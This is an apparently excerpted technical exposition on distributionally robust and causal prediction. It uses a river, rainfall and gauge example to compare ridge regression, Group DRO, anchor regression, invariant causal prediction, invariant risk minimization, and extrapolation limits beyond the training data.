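$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-b^\top(X+\xi))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big]+\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\xi_k^2]\,b_k^2.$$

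If each error can have a mean square of up to $\gamma$, the worst case for every $b$ is the one where all of them reach it. The minimax problem is then

$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_k b_k^2.$$

This is ridge regression, which statisticians ordinarily use to keep coefficients small when data are scarce. (The lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, has a similar interpretation.) For the river, the solution is

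$$b=\frac{(1+\gamma,\;1+2\gamma)}{\gamma^2+4\gamma+2}.$$

Compare this with independent shifts of the same size in the *assignments* of rain and gauge, where the minimax weight on the gauge is $1/(2+\gamma)$ and the rest goes to the rain:

| Mean square $\gamma$ | Rain and gauge weights, errors in the records | Rain and gauge weights, shifts in the assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
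| 1 | 0.29 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.09 and 0.17 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 98 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.99 and 0.01 |

For the gauge, a recording error is equivalent to a shift in its assignment, because nothing depends on the gauge. The two disturbances differ only for the rain. More rainfall raises the river, so the forecast should rise too, but recording too much rain makes the forecast wrong because the river hasn't changed. As shifts in the assignments grow, they lead to the causal coefficients, because the river still responds to rain in the same way. Larger and larger errors in the records make both covariates useless, and ridge regression gives the gauge nearly twice the weight of the rain because the gauge covaries more with the river.

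### Mixtures of known groups

In Group DRO, the analyst divides the training data into groups, such as hospitals or years, and takes the worst case over all mixtures of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, as it does under label shift, where the groups are the classes.

Take the two years from the DRIG example, one with a sound gauge and one with a random offset of variance 1. For a predictor with weight $c$ on the gauge and $1-c$ on the rain, the risks are

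$$R_0=(1-c)^2+c^2,\qquad R_1=R_0+c^2.$$

The second year is always at least as bad, so Group DRO minimises $R_1$ and gives the gauge a weight of one third. This protects against any mixture of good and bad years like those on record, but not against a worse year.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, change one thing: they let some of the weights on the group risks be negative. With weight $-\gamma$ on the sound year and $1+\gamma$ on the bad one, the combined risk is

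$$-\gamma R_0+(1+\gamma)R_1=R_0+(1+\gamma)\,c^2.$$

This equals the risk when the gauge offset has variance $1+\gamma$, a variance that no mixture of the two years has. The best weight on the gauge is then $1/(3+\gamma)$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows. Negative weights on the groups therefore extrapolate the difference between them, as DRIG does, while ordinary weights only interpolate.

For linear models with additive shifts, Wang and colleagues prove that this approach recovers the causal coefficients if the environments differ in the right ways. Two environments can be enough, regardless of the number of covariates. Subtracting risks generally makes the problem nonconvex, but under their conditions every stationary point is a global optimum, so standard gradient methods work without getting stuck at a poor solution.

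### The set that leads to the causal solution

Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, starts from the set of distributions that interventions generate. *From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation* (2023), a summary of that work, gives the argument for a linear model $Y := \beta^\top X + N_Y$ and interventions that fix all the covariates at once, $do(X:=x)$. The covariates are then constants and independent of the noise, so a predictor with coefficients $b$ has the risk

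$$\mathrm{Var}(N_Y)+\big((\beta-b)^\top x\big)^2.$$

The second term is zero for $b=\beta$ and unbounded for any other $b$, so only the causal coefficients have finite worst-case risk.

The parent predictor can be worst-case optimal even when the interventions are weak. If the interventions in the river example set rain and gauge only to values between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the half-and-half predictor has a worst-case risk of 1.01 and the parent predictor has 1. The advantage is small, but the parent predictor still has a lower worst-case risk than every other linear predictor. So the minimax predictor is the causal solution for a small set of hard interventions, least squares for a divergence ball of any size, and a constant forecast for a large Wasserstein ball.

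In this sense the causal solution is a special case of DRO. Its set of distributions extends without limit in some directions, which is why Christiansen and colleagues can guarantee performance on distributions that are far from the training data in any common metric. In other directions the set has no width, because the river's response to rain may not change even slightly. A ball around the training distribution extends in every direction, so it includes changes to that response. For anchor regression, Bühlmann describes the set as amplifications of the differences observed in the data, so there too the directions don't come from a distance.

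### Building causal structure into a ball

Several recent papers, which use "causal" in more than one sense, keep the ball but restrict which distributions it may contain. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires that, given the old covariates, the new ones do not depend on the old outcome. An adversary can then no longer use the river to decide how to alter the rain record. But the adversary can still alter the record without changing the river, so this restriction does not keep the mechanism of $Y$ fixed.

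*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) uses a structural causal model without hidden confounding to define an ambiguity set that keeps all the structural equations and lets only the distributions of the independent noises vary. The paper proves that at a given radius this set lies inside the one that preserves only the causal graph, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball. In a simulation with age and education, the worst-case mean squared difference between the two variables was 5.5% higher over the graph-based set than over the smaller set at radius 0.1, and 30% higher at radius 0.4.

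Keeping the equations also helps with small samples. For an ordinary ball in $d$ dimensions, the radius needed to cover the true distribution shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of records. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. For the structural set with squared costs, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

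But even this set does not make predicting from the parents optimal, because it allows the noise of $Y$ to change as easily as the noise of the gauge. If we measure distance by the squared changes in the noises, rain and gauge are equally unreliable measurements of the river, and with Gaussian noises the half-and-half predictor is the best linear one at every radius. To get the causal solution, the analyst has to assume that interventions can change the other noises but not the noise of $Y$.

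Visentin and Cheridito make this assumption directly in their main robustness theorem. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution that preserves the conditional distribution of the outcomes given their parents and keeps the parents within their training support. The best predictor among functions of the parents is minimax over this set among all functions. The proof again uses the shuffling argument. The theorem extends the 2018 result of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues from squared error to general objectives and states the support condition explicitly.

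A second theorem uses the $G$-causal Wasserstein distance, where $G$ is the causal graph. This distance pairs draws from two distributions variable by variable, in causal order, and each pairing may depend on earlier variables only through the parents. Visentin and Cheridito prove that the lowest expected loss achievable from the parents is continuous in the distribution under this distance, if the objective is convex in the prediction and suitably smooth in the outcome. Under the ordinary Wasserstein distance, it can jump. In their example, $X$ is $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability and $Y$ is its sign, so $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly for every $\varepsilon>0$. At $\varepsilon=0$, $X$ is constant but $Y$ is still 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, so the lowest expected loss is 1. The ordinary distance between the two cases is only $\varepsilon$, because one can pair equal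 values of $Y$ and move $X$ by $\varepsilon$. The $G$-causal distance stays near 1 because it pairs $X$ first and then $Y$ given $X$, which mismatches half of the outcomes.

This matters when training on synthetic data because a generator's output can be very close to the real distribution in the ordinary sense and still get the relation between parents and outcome wrong. In their experiments, parent regressions trained on data from ordinary generative models were robust to interventions but had clearly higher worst-case errors than those trained on data from a generator that respects the graph, which has to be known in advance. Neither theorem shows that the parent regression is minimax over a ball in the $G$-causal distance, and such a ball can contain changes to the outcome's own assignment.

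Yang and colleagues build their set of environments by reweighting a single training distribution according to the predictor's own forecasts, for example by keeping only the cases with low forecasts, so they need neither a graph nor several observed environments. They penalize predictors whose accuracy varies across these artificial environments. The causal function is equally accurate in all of them if the noise of $Y$ is independent of the function's value. However, reweighting by covariates leaves the distribution of $Y$ given all covariates unchanged, so it never produces an environment with a broken gauge. In the Gaussian river example, the half-and-half predictor is just as accurate at low forecasts as at high ones, so the penalty does not rule it out. Yang and colleagues need a further orthogonality condition to single out the causal function.

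The table gives the best linear predictor for each set, with the river weights for Gaussian noises.

| Set of distributions | Optimal predictor | Weights on rain and gauge | What one must know to specify the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | Least squares | 0.5 and 0.5 | Nothing beyond the training data |
| All distributions with the training means and covariances | Least squares | 0.5 and 0.5 | The moments |
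| Kullback-Leibler ball | Least squares, if all variables are jointly Gaussian | 0.5 and 0.5 at every radius | The radius |
| Wasserstein ball in which only covariates move | Coefficients shrunk towards zero | 0 and 0 from radius 1.58 | The cost of moving each covariate, and the radius |
| Independent errors in the records | Ridge regression | Towards 0 and 0 as the errors grow | The largest mean square of each error |
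| Mixtures of training groups | Lowest maximum group risk | 0.67 and 0.33 for the two years above | The group labels |
| Same equations, different noises | Depends on the model | 0.5 and 0.5 at every radius | All structural equations, and the radius |
| Shifts of the covariates up to mean square $m$ | The bounded-shift formula; anchor regression or DRIG if future shifts amplify past ones | $1-\tfrac{1}{2+m}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2+m}$ | The directions and sizes of the shifts, or anchors or environments and a factor $\gamma$ |
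| Arbitrary interventions on some covariates | Regression on the stable blanket | 1 and 0 if the gauge is among them | The graph around $Y$, and which covariates are open to intervention |
| Arbitrary interventions on everything except $Y$, no hidden confounding | Parent regression | 1 and 0 | The parents of $Y$ |

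## Can training data reveal which predictor is optimal?

The optimality results so far assume that the analyst knows something about the causal structure. Suppose instead that a hydrologist inherits a file with the river level $Y$ and two covariates, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The first is rainfall, but nobody has noted what the second is. It could be the gauge of the running example. It could also be the flow of a side stream, which swells with the rain and empties into the river:

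$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad X_2 := X_1 + M, \qquad Y := 0.5\,X_1 + 0.5\,X_2 + e,$$

where $N_1$, $M$ and $e$ are independent with mean 0 and variances 1, 2 and 0.5. Both models give the same variances and covariances for the three columns. If the noises are Gaussian, the models therefore have exactly the same training distribution, and adding more records of the same kind won't help to tell them apart.

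But they call for different predictors. If $X_2$ is a gauge, the only parent is $X_1$. If it is a side stream, both covariates are parents, and the parent regression is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. Here are the risks when someone shifts $X_2$ by $s$, by moving the gauge or by diverting water into the stream:

| Predictor | Risk if $X_2$ is a gauge | Risk if $X_2$ is a side stream |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1$ | $1 + 0.25\,s^2$ |
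| $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | $0.5 + 0.25\,s^2$ | $0.5$ |
| $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | $0.625 + 0.0625\,s^2$ | $0.625 + 0.0625\,s^2$ |

Each model's optimal predictor has unbounded risk in the other model. The compromise in the last row does better if shifts are bounded. If their mean square is at most 8, its worst-case risk over both models is 1.125, compared with 3 for $X_1$ and 2.5 for the half-and-half predictor. But its risk also grows without limit as $s$ grows. To keep its risk bounded, a linear predictor needs a weight of 0 on $X_2$ in one model and 0.5 in the other, so no single linear predictor has bounded risk in both.

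### Distribution generalization

Christiansen and colleagues have a definition for what goes wrong here. Fix a class of models, an intervention class $\mathcal{I}$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate predictors. A training distribution admits distribution generalization to $\mathcal{I}$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is one predictor $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ such that

$$\sup_{i\in\mathcal{I}} R_i(f^*) \;\le\; \inf_{\hat f\in\mathcal{F}}\,\sup_{i\in\mathcal{I}} R_i(\hat f) + \varepsilon$$

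in *every* model of the class that fits the training distribution. A single predictor has to be nearly minimax in all the models that the data leave open. For the river file this is impossible, even with bounded shifts. At a limit of 8, the minimax weight on $X_2$ is 0.1 if it is a gauge and 0.5 if it is a stream.

By Proposition 4.1, it is sufficient for generalization that all models that fit the training distribution also imply the same test distributions. The minimax problem is then the same for all of these models, so finding the optimal predictor doesn't require knowing which one is true.

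A more practical condition is the paper's Assumption 1, which requires all models that fit the training distribution to have the same causal function on the training support. It fails for the river file, where the causal function is $X_1$ in one model and $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ in the other. It holds when there are suitable instruments, and it holds even without them in linear models with non-Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise doesn't help in this way because a Gaussian distribution contains no information beyond its means and covariances.

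By Proposition 4.3, Assumption 1 is enough for generalization if the interventions keep the covariates within the training support and the class is of one of two kinds:

- At least one intervention removes the confounding. The causal function is then minimax in every model that fits, and by Assumption 1 it is the same function in all of them.
- All interventions preserve the confounding, as shifts do. The causal function $f$ need not be minimax, but the analyst can use it to construct the test data. For each training record, subtract $f(X)$ from $Y$ to get the remainder $\xi$, shift the covariates, and add $\xi$ to the value of $f$ at the new covariates. Proposition 4.1 then applies.

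In the river file, the construction does not change the river level if $X_2$ is a gauge and raises it by $0.5s$ if $X_2$ is a stream. An analyst who knows $f$ can therefore find the best weight for any limit on the shifts, although it usually differs from the causal weight.

Even knowing $f$ doesn't help with every kind of intervention. Proposition 4.2 gives a counterexample, which we can put in terms of rain $X$ and unrecorded warmth $H$. Warmth brings meltwater with variance 1, the river also has its own noise with variance 1, and an instrument has revealed the causal slope $\beta$. Now someone makes it rain exactly one unit per degree of warmth, so that $X := H$. How much rain is that? The training data can't tell us, because nobody recorded $H$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ in degrees could be anything. A predictor with slope $\beta + t$ has the risk

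$$1 + (1 - t\sigma)^2.$$

The best slope is $t = 1/\sigma$, with risk 1. When $\sigma = 1$, this is $t = 1$, but that slope has risk 82 when $\sigma = 10$. The training distribution is the same for every $\sigma$, so no slope is nearly optimal in all the models that fit. The causal slope has risk 2 for every $\sigma$. It is never optimal here, but it is the only slope whose excess risk over the optimum is bounded across these models.

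### What a second environment adds

Suppose the file also covers a second year, in which $X_2$ has an extra random shift with variance 1. For each set of covariates, we can now check whether the distribution of $Y$ given that set is the same in both years.

| Covariates | If $X_2$ is a gauge | If $X_2$ is a side stream |
|---|---|---|
| none | same | variance of $Y$ rises from 2 to 2.25 |
| $X_1$ | same | residual variance rises from 1 to 1.25 |
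| $X_2$ | slope falls from 0.67 to 0.5 | slope falls from 0.67 to 0.63 |
| both | weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.67 and 0.33 | same |

The two models now make different predictions about the data, so with enough records we can tell whether $X_2$ is a stream or a gauge. Invariant causal prediction, Peters and colleagues' method, automates this check. It tests every subset of the covariates for invariance across the environments, then reports the covariates common to all the subsets that pass. If $X_2$ is a stream, only the full set passes, and the method correctly reports both covariates. If it is a gauge, both $\{X_1\}$ and the empty set pass. They have no covariate in common, so the method reports nothing. It would report $X_1$ if there were also a year with more variable rain, because the empty set would then fail.

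If no environment acts on $Y$, there is no hidden confounding, and the tests have error level $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every covariate the method reports is a parent of $Y$. The method can report a non-parent only if it wrongly rejects the true set of parents, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, so there is no need to correct for the number of tests. Bühlmann points out that the guarantee holds even if the environments don't differ.

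However, the method has low power. Bühlmann says the intersection is often conservative, and in the cases where the method provably finds all the parents, the environments perturb essentially every variable. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that with too few interventions, the method easily returns the empty set. An empty result does not mean that $Y$ has no causes, or that the forecast should ignore the covariates.

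Which sets pass if there is unlimited data? Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, answers this under two conditions on the environments:

- Parent activation: for every set that lacks a parent of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given the set differs between some environments.
- Descendant activation: the same is true for every set that contains a descendant of $Y$.

The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendant of $Y$. The parents are the smallest such set, but there are others if another non-descendant is available, such as rainfall in a distant valley. If only the gauge shifts in a given year, the first condition fails and the second holds, which is why the empty set passed above. If only the rain becomes more variable, the first condition holds and the second fails, so $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ both pass.

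A set can also pass by coincidence if the test compares only regression coefficients. In an example from Gu and colleagues, $Y$ has variance 1, and its effect is $0.5\,Y$ in one environment and $2Y$ in the other, plus noise of variance 1 in both. The regression of $Y$ on this effect has slope 0.4 in both environments, but the residual variances are 0.8 and 0.2, so comparing them would reveal the difference.

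Testing whole distributions is harder, though. Patel tried two natural designs at a nominal error level of 5%, and they wrongly rejected invariance 49% and 100% of the time. The design Patel finally chose still wrongly rejects invariance somewhat more than 5% of the time. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction depends on the accuracy of these tests, so their errors weaken it in practice.

### Choosing a predictor from the invariant sets

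Someone who wants forecasts can instead look for the invariant set that predicts best, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proposed in 2018. Kühne and colleagues show that no invariant set predicts better than the stable blanket if the sets are invariant over all the interventions that can occur and no dependencies cancel by accident. The analyst can then predict as well as with the stable blanket without knowing the graph.

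The analyst can test invariance only over the training environments. Suppose again that $X_2$ is a gauge, and that only the variability of the rain differs between the two years. Both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ pass the test, and the second predicts better, so the method selects the half-and-half predictor. That is the right choice unless somebody later intervenes on the gauge, which would make it a bad one. On the same data, invariant causal prediction reports only $X_1$, a more cautious answer that would be better under such an intervention.

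Relying on a single set of covariates is also fragile, because one wrong test decision can change the predictor completely. Stabilized regression, by Pfister and colleagues, instead averages regressions on many sets. It gives positive weight only to sets that pass the invariance test and predict well enough, using a bootstrap to choose the cutoff for predictive performance. Kühne and colleagues adapted it to binary outcomes. Since 20 covariates have over a million subsets, they suggest screening the covariates first, for example with a regression that sets small coefficients to zero.

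### Invariant risk minimization

Selecting covariates makes little sense when the input is a photograph, because no single pixel causes anything. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which learns features from the raw input instead. It looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. This is hard to optimise directly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the average risk. The penalty is zero if multiplying all forecasts by a constant would not improve them in any environment.

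The method attracted a lot of follow-up work, much of it critical. Patel reports that later papers found that the penalty may not capture the intended invariance, that the method does worse outside the setting it assumes, and that its gains over ordinary training often cannot be reproduced. Kostin and colleagues attribute many failures of invariance-based methods to training environments that do not identify the invariant predictor.

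A river with two gauges shows how this can happen. Each gauge measures the river's level with noise of variance 1. The first gauge also has a random offset of variance 1 in the first year, and the second gauge has one in the second year. Regression on the pooled data gives rainfall a weight of $3/7$ and each gauge a weight of $2/7$. Its risk is $3/7$ in both years, and rescaling its forecasts would not improve them in either year, so the penalty is zero. Since no linear predictor has a lower average risk, invariant risk minimization returns this regression however heavily we weight the penalty. If one gauge is later off by 10, the regression's risk rises from 0.43 to 8.6.

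The problem arises because the two years happen to balance, which would no longer hold if a third year were added in which both gauges wobble. The practical shortcut does not cause it, because with Gaussian noises the forecasts also satisfy the original criterion. Testing subsets would have revealed the problem with only two years of data, since the best weights on the gauges are 0.2 and 0.4 in one year and 0.4 and 0.2 in the other.

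### How hard is the search?

Subset methods may have to try exponentially many sets, and researchers long suspected that this was unavoidable. Gu and colleagues proved it in 2025, assuming P ≠ NP. They showed that even when all the covariances in two environments are known exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of covariates has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. A fast general method for this problem would therefore also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

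The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of $k$ clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause can hold in seven ways, and the translation creates one covariate for each way, plus one extra covariate, making $7k+1$ in total. In the first environment, the covariates are uncorrelated and each has covariance 1 with $Y$, so every chosen covariate gets the coefficient 1. In the second environment, covariates that stand for contradictory choices are correlated in a way that would change their coefficients if both were chosen. The extra covariate ensures that an invariant set contains exactly one of the seven covariates for each clause. The invariant sets therefore correspond one-to-one to the puzzle's solutions.

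The problem stays hard even if we know that at most one such set exists, and finding a good approximation to an invariant predictor is also hard. More data wouldn't help, because the problem already assumes exact covariances. But these results are about the worst case and don't show that typical problems are hard. Methods that assume additive shifts, such as anchor regression, run quickly because that assumption removes the need to search.

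Gu and colleagues also offer a fast method for a special case. If the parents of $Y$ are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, it is enough to look at one covariate at a time and see whether its own regression slope changes. With covariates scaled to have average variance 1, their estimator minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\bar R(b) + \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|b_j|,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk over the environments and $w_j$ measures how much the forecast from covariate $j$ alone varies between them. In the two-year file with a gauge, the slope on rain is 1 in both years, so rain incurs no penalty. The slope on the gauge changes from 0.67 to 0.5, and its weight in the predictor falls steadily from 0.4 at $\gamma = 0$ to zero at $\gamma \approx 3.5$. At that point the estimator has found the causal function. For less convenient cases, a more general version looks at larger sets of covariates,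 at a higher computing cost.

### When the data settle only part of the answer

Even unlimited computing power cannot replace environments that nobody has observed. In the linear model of Kostin and colleagues, the data identify the causal coefficients $\beta$ only along the directions of the training shifts. If future shifts stay within those directions, the minimax predictor is still identifiable. If they don't, several models fit, and each has its own worst-case risk. The *worst-case robust risk* of a predictor is the largest of these,

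$$\sup_{\theta \text{ fits the training data}}\;\; \sup_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\; R_{i,\theta}(b),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown coefficients and noise covariances. This is the standard we used for the compromise at the start of the section, which had to work for a gauge and for a stream.

Without further assumptions this risk can be infinite for every predictor, so they assume that $\lVert\beta\rVert \le C$. Let $\beta_S$ be the part of $\beta$ that the training data identify. The rest can then have a length of up to $C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert\beta_S\rVert^2}$. Let future shifts have second moments of up to $\gamma M$ in the directions already seen and a mean square of up to $\gamma'$ in each of the new directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. With $R_0(b)$ for the risk in an unshifted training environment, the worst-case robust risk is

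$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert\big)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta_S - b)^\top M\,(\beta_S - b) + R_0(b).$$

The first term is the loss from not knowing the coefficients, which may be as large as the bound allows and have the opposite sign to the predictor's. Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best predictor therefore does not use the new directions ($R^\top b = 0$). For smaller $\gamma'$, it uses some of the information in them.

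For the river file with a single unshifted year, suppose that only $X_2$ can shift later, with mean square up to $m$. A predictor with weight $b \geq 0$ on $X_2$ and $1-b$ on $X_1$ has the worst-case robust risk

$$m\,(C + b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2,$$

and the best weight is $b = (1 - Cm)/(2+m)$, or zero if that is negative. With $C = 1$, the weight is 0.5 at $m = 0$, 0.2 at $m = 0.5$ and zero from $m = 1$ on. The hydrologist then uses $X_1$ alone, just as if $X_2$ were known to be a gauge, without having learned what it is. (The earlier compromise had a weight of 0.25 because it considered only two causal coefficients for $X_2$, 0 and 0.5. Now the coefficient can be anything from $-1$ to 1, and the middle of that range is 0.)

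When shifts occur in new directions, the best achievable risk grows with $\gamma'$ at the rate $C_{\ker}^2$. The risks of two existing methods, least squares and anchor regression, grow at the rate $(C_{\ker} + \lVert R^\top b\rVert)^2$, which is larger unless their coefficients in those directions are zero. In the river file with $C = 1$ and $m = 8$, the worst-case robust risk is 18.5 for least squares and 9 for the best predictor. If all the shifts are in new directions, anchor regression has no advantage over least squares in this rate.

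In simulations by Kostin and colleagues where the shifts included new directions, all methods got worse as the shifts grew, but error rose much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the predictor designed for this case. A benchmark that tests only familiar shifts would not show this difference.

### Recovering the causal function from one distribution

The river file with one year of data could not reveal the optimal predictor because the noises were Gaussian. With non-Gaussian noise, the shape of the errors can contain causal information. Yang and colleagues use this information in their October 2026 method, which creates synthetic environments by reweighting the training data according to the predictor's forecasts.

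Reweighting by the forecast leaves a predictor's risk unchanged exactly if its mean squared error is the same at every forecast level. To measure departures from this, let $r = (Y - g(X))^2$ be the squared error of a predictor $g$. The penalty is

$$T(g) = \int \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le t\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\Pr(g(X)\le t)\Big)^2 dP_g(t),$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of the forecasts. For each threshold $t$, the bracket compares the squared error that falls on forecasts below $t$ with the share we would expect if errors were equally large everywhere. The method minimises $\mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\,T(g)$. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the causal function $g_0$, apart from regularity conditions, under two assumptions:

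1. The outcome has the assignment $Y := g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $g_0(X)$. It may depend on other aspects of the covariates, so these can include effects of $Y$.
2. No candidate predictor with equal accuracy at all forecast levels has forecasts that correlate with $\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues call this orthogonality.

Given both, the risk of any equally accurate candidate $g$ is

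$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathbb{E}\big[(g(X)-g_0(X))^2\big],$$

because the cross term vanishes. The causal function is therefore the candidate with the lowest risk.

In the Gaussian river example, the half-and-half predictor has zero penalty but violates the second assumption, because its forecasts have a covariance of 0.5 with $e_Y$. It also has the lowest risk, so the method returns it for every $\lambda$. With uniform noises, its penalty is no longer zero. Its forecast can reach its highest values only if the noises of the river and the gauge are both near their maximum, and these noises then nearly cancel in the error, so the highest forecasts are almost exact. The parent predictor's penalty is still zero, because its error is $e_Y$, which doesn't depend on the rain.

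Orthogonality concerns all candidates, so ruling out one rival does not establish it. It can fail under hidden confounding, and data from a single distribution are not enough to test it. Yang and colleagues provide a test of equal accuracy, but they stress that passing it doesn't show that a predictor is causal. If the assumed model is wrong, the method approaches the lowest-risk predictors among those with equal accuracy, whether or not they are causal. To gain causal knowledge from one distribution, the method relies on assumptions about noise instead of assumptions about environments.

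### Does robust behaviour require a causal model?

Conversely, a sufficiently robust agent's behaviour can reveal causal relations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision based on some observations. Its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. If we know the agent's optimal policies for a large enough set of interventions, we can almost always reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that affect its objective. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret. The theorems assume that the decision doesn't influence the environment, that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, and that all variables have finitely many values. They also require much more than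 a low worst-case risk. The agent has to do nearly as well as possible after *each* intervention, and its policy can depend on which one has occurred. In the river example, it would have to correct the gauge for every known offset, and we could learn from these corrections that moving the gauge doesn't move the river. We couldn't learn this from the parent predictor's forecasts, because it never uses the gauge, even though it is minimax. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt this well involves learning the causal relations, so it is impossible when the training data can't determine them. Other kinds of generalization can require less causal knowledge. For example, according to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent can generalize across tasks without knowing the causal relations between variables at the same point in time.

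## What happens outside the range of the training data?

Even an analyst who knows the parents of $Y$ has to estimate how $Y$ depends on them, and the training data show this only for parent values that have occurred. In the river example, let the training rainfall be uniform between $-1.73$ and $1.73$, which keeps its variance at 1. The river rises by one unit per unit of rain until it tops its banks at 2, and any further water spreads over the fields:

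$$Y := \min(X_1, 2) + e_Y.$$

No training day is wet enough to reach the banks, so the records have the same distribution as if the river had no banks, and the parent regression is still $X_1$. Now fix the rainfall at various values, with the gauge working normally:

| Rainfall | Risk of $X_1$ | Risk of $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | Risk of $X_2$ | Risk of the causal function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
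| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 65 | 16.5 | 1 | 1 |

The optimality theorem still holds for the causal function, which has risk 1 at every rainfall. But nobody can learn that function from these records, even if they know that rain is the only parent. The gauge does better than the parent regression here because it measures the river whether or not the banks hold. If someone can also move the gauge, both predictors can fail.

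### Which interventions leave the training range

The case for predicting from the parents relies on strong interventions, but without hidden confounding these only have to be strong on the effects of $Y$, so the parent regression need not extrapolate. If a gauge is off by 100, its readings fall far outside the training range, but the parent regression doesn't use them, and the rainfall stays within its training range.

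Under hidden confounding there is a real conflict, because the result for linear models needs unlimited shifts of all covariates, parents included. (A confounding-removing intervention avoids the conflict if it stays within the range.)

Christiansen and colleagues call a set of interventions support-reducing if every covariate value it can produce also lies in the training support, and support-extending otherwise. Gaussian rainfall has unlimited support, so no intervention on it is formally support-extending. In practice, though, a finite dataset covers only part of that support. The wettest of 1,000 Gaussian days is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a flexible regression has no data to fit beyond that.

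A combination of values can also lie outside the training data even when each value appears in it. Suppose two neighbouring valleys each had wet and dry days in the training data, but they were always wet or dry on the same days. A day that is wet in one valley and dry in the other is then outside the joint support.

### Classes of functions that settle the matter

For support-reducing interventions, it is enough that the training data identify the causal function on the training support (Assumption 1 of the previous section). For support-extending interventions, Christiansen and colleagues add Assumption 2, under which any two candidate functions that agree on the training support agree everywhere.

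Linear functions satisfy this condition if the training covariates vary in every direction. Polynomials of a fixed degree and other weighted sums of known functions satisfy it if none of the functions being summed is a weighted sum of the others on the support. Differentiable functions that continue in a straight line from the edge of the support also satisfy it.

Under both assumptions, Proposition 4.4 gives distribution generalization for the same two kinds of intervention class as Proposition 4.3. The proof adds the step that all models that fit the training data have the same causal function everywhere, so it no longer matters where the interventions move the covariates.

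Assumption 2 doesn't specify which class is right, and different classes can give very different predictions. For example, $\sin x$ and the cubic $x - x^3/6$ differ by less than 0.01 for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and with noise of variance 1, telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of records. At $x = 4$, however, the first is $-0.8$ and the second is $-6.7$. An analyst who assumes either cubics or sine waves gets a unique answer there, but has to choose between them using something other than the data.

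### If any continuous function is possible

If the analyst assumes only that the causal function is continuous, generalization is impossible when the interventions reach a whole region outside the support of the training data (Proposition 4.7).

Suppose that people can set the rainfall to any value up to 4, and take any continuous predictor $\hat f$. Imagine a river whose causal function equals the true one over the training range, equals $\hat f(x) + \gamma$ for $x$ between 3 and 4, and joins the two pieces continuously. This river would have produced the same training data. At a rainfall of 4, $\hat f$ has risk $1 + \gamma^2$, while the imagined river's causal function has risk 1. Since $\gamma$ can be any number, the excess risk of $\hat f$ has no upper limit.

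In the general proof, the intervention reaches the unseen region only with some probability $p$, and hidden confounding may offset part of the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk of $\hat f$ is still at least $\gamma^2 p - 2\gamma\sigma\sqrt p$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This lower bound also grows without limit as $\gamma$ increases.

The argument applies to every $\hat f$, including the true causal function. Even if the analyst had that function, the training data would give no reason to trust it outside their range.

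### A limit on the slope

Between fixing the class completely and assuming only continuity, one can limit how fast the function changes. Let $K$ be the largest possible slope, and $\delta$ the furthest that an intervention can take the covariates from the training support. Suppose Assumption 1 holds and at least one intervention removes the confounding, so that the causal function is minimax. Proposition 4.5 then says that any function in the class that agrees with the causal function on the support has a worst-case risk that exceeds the best possible one by at most

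$$4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\sigma.$$

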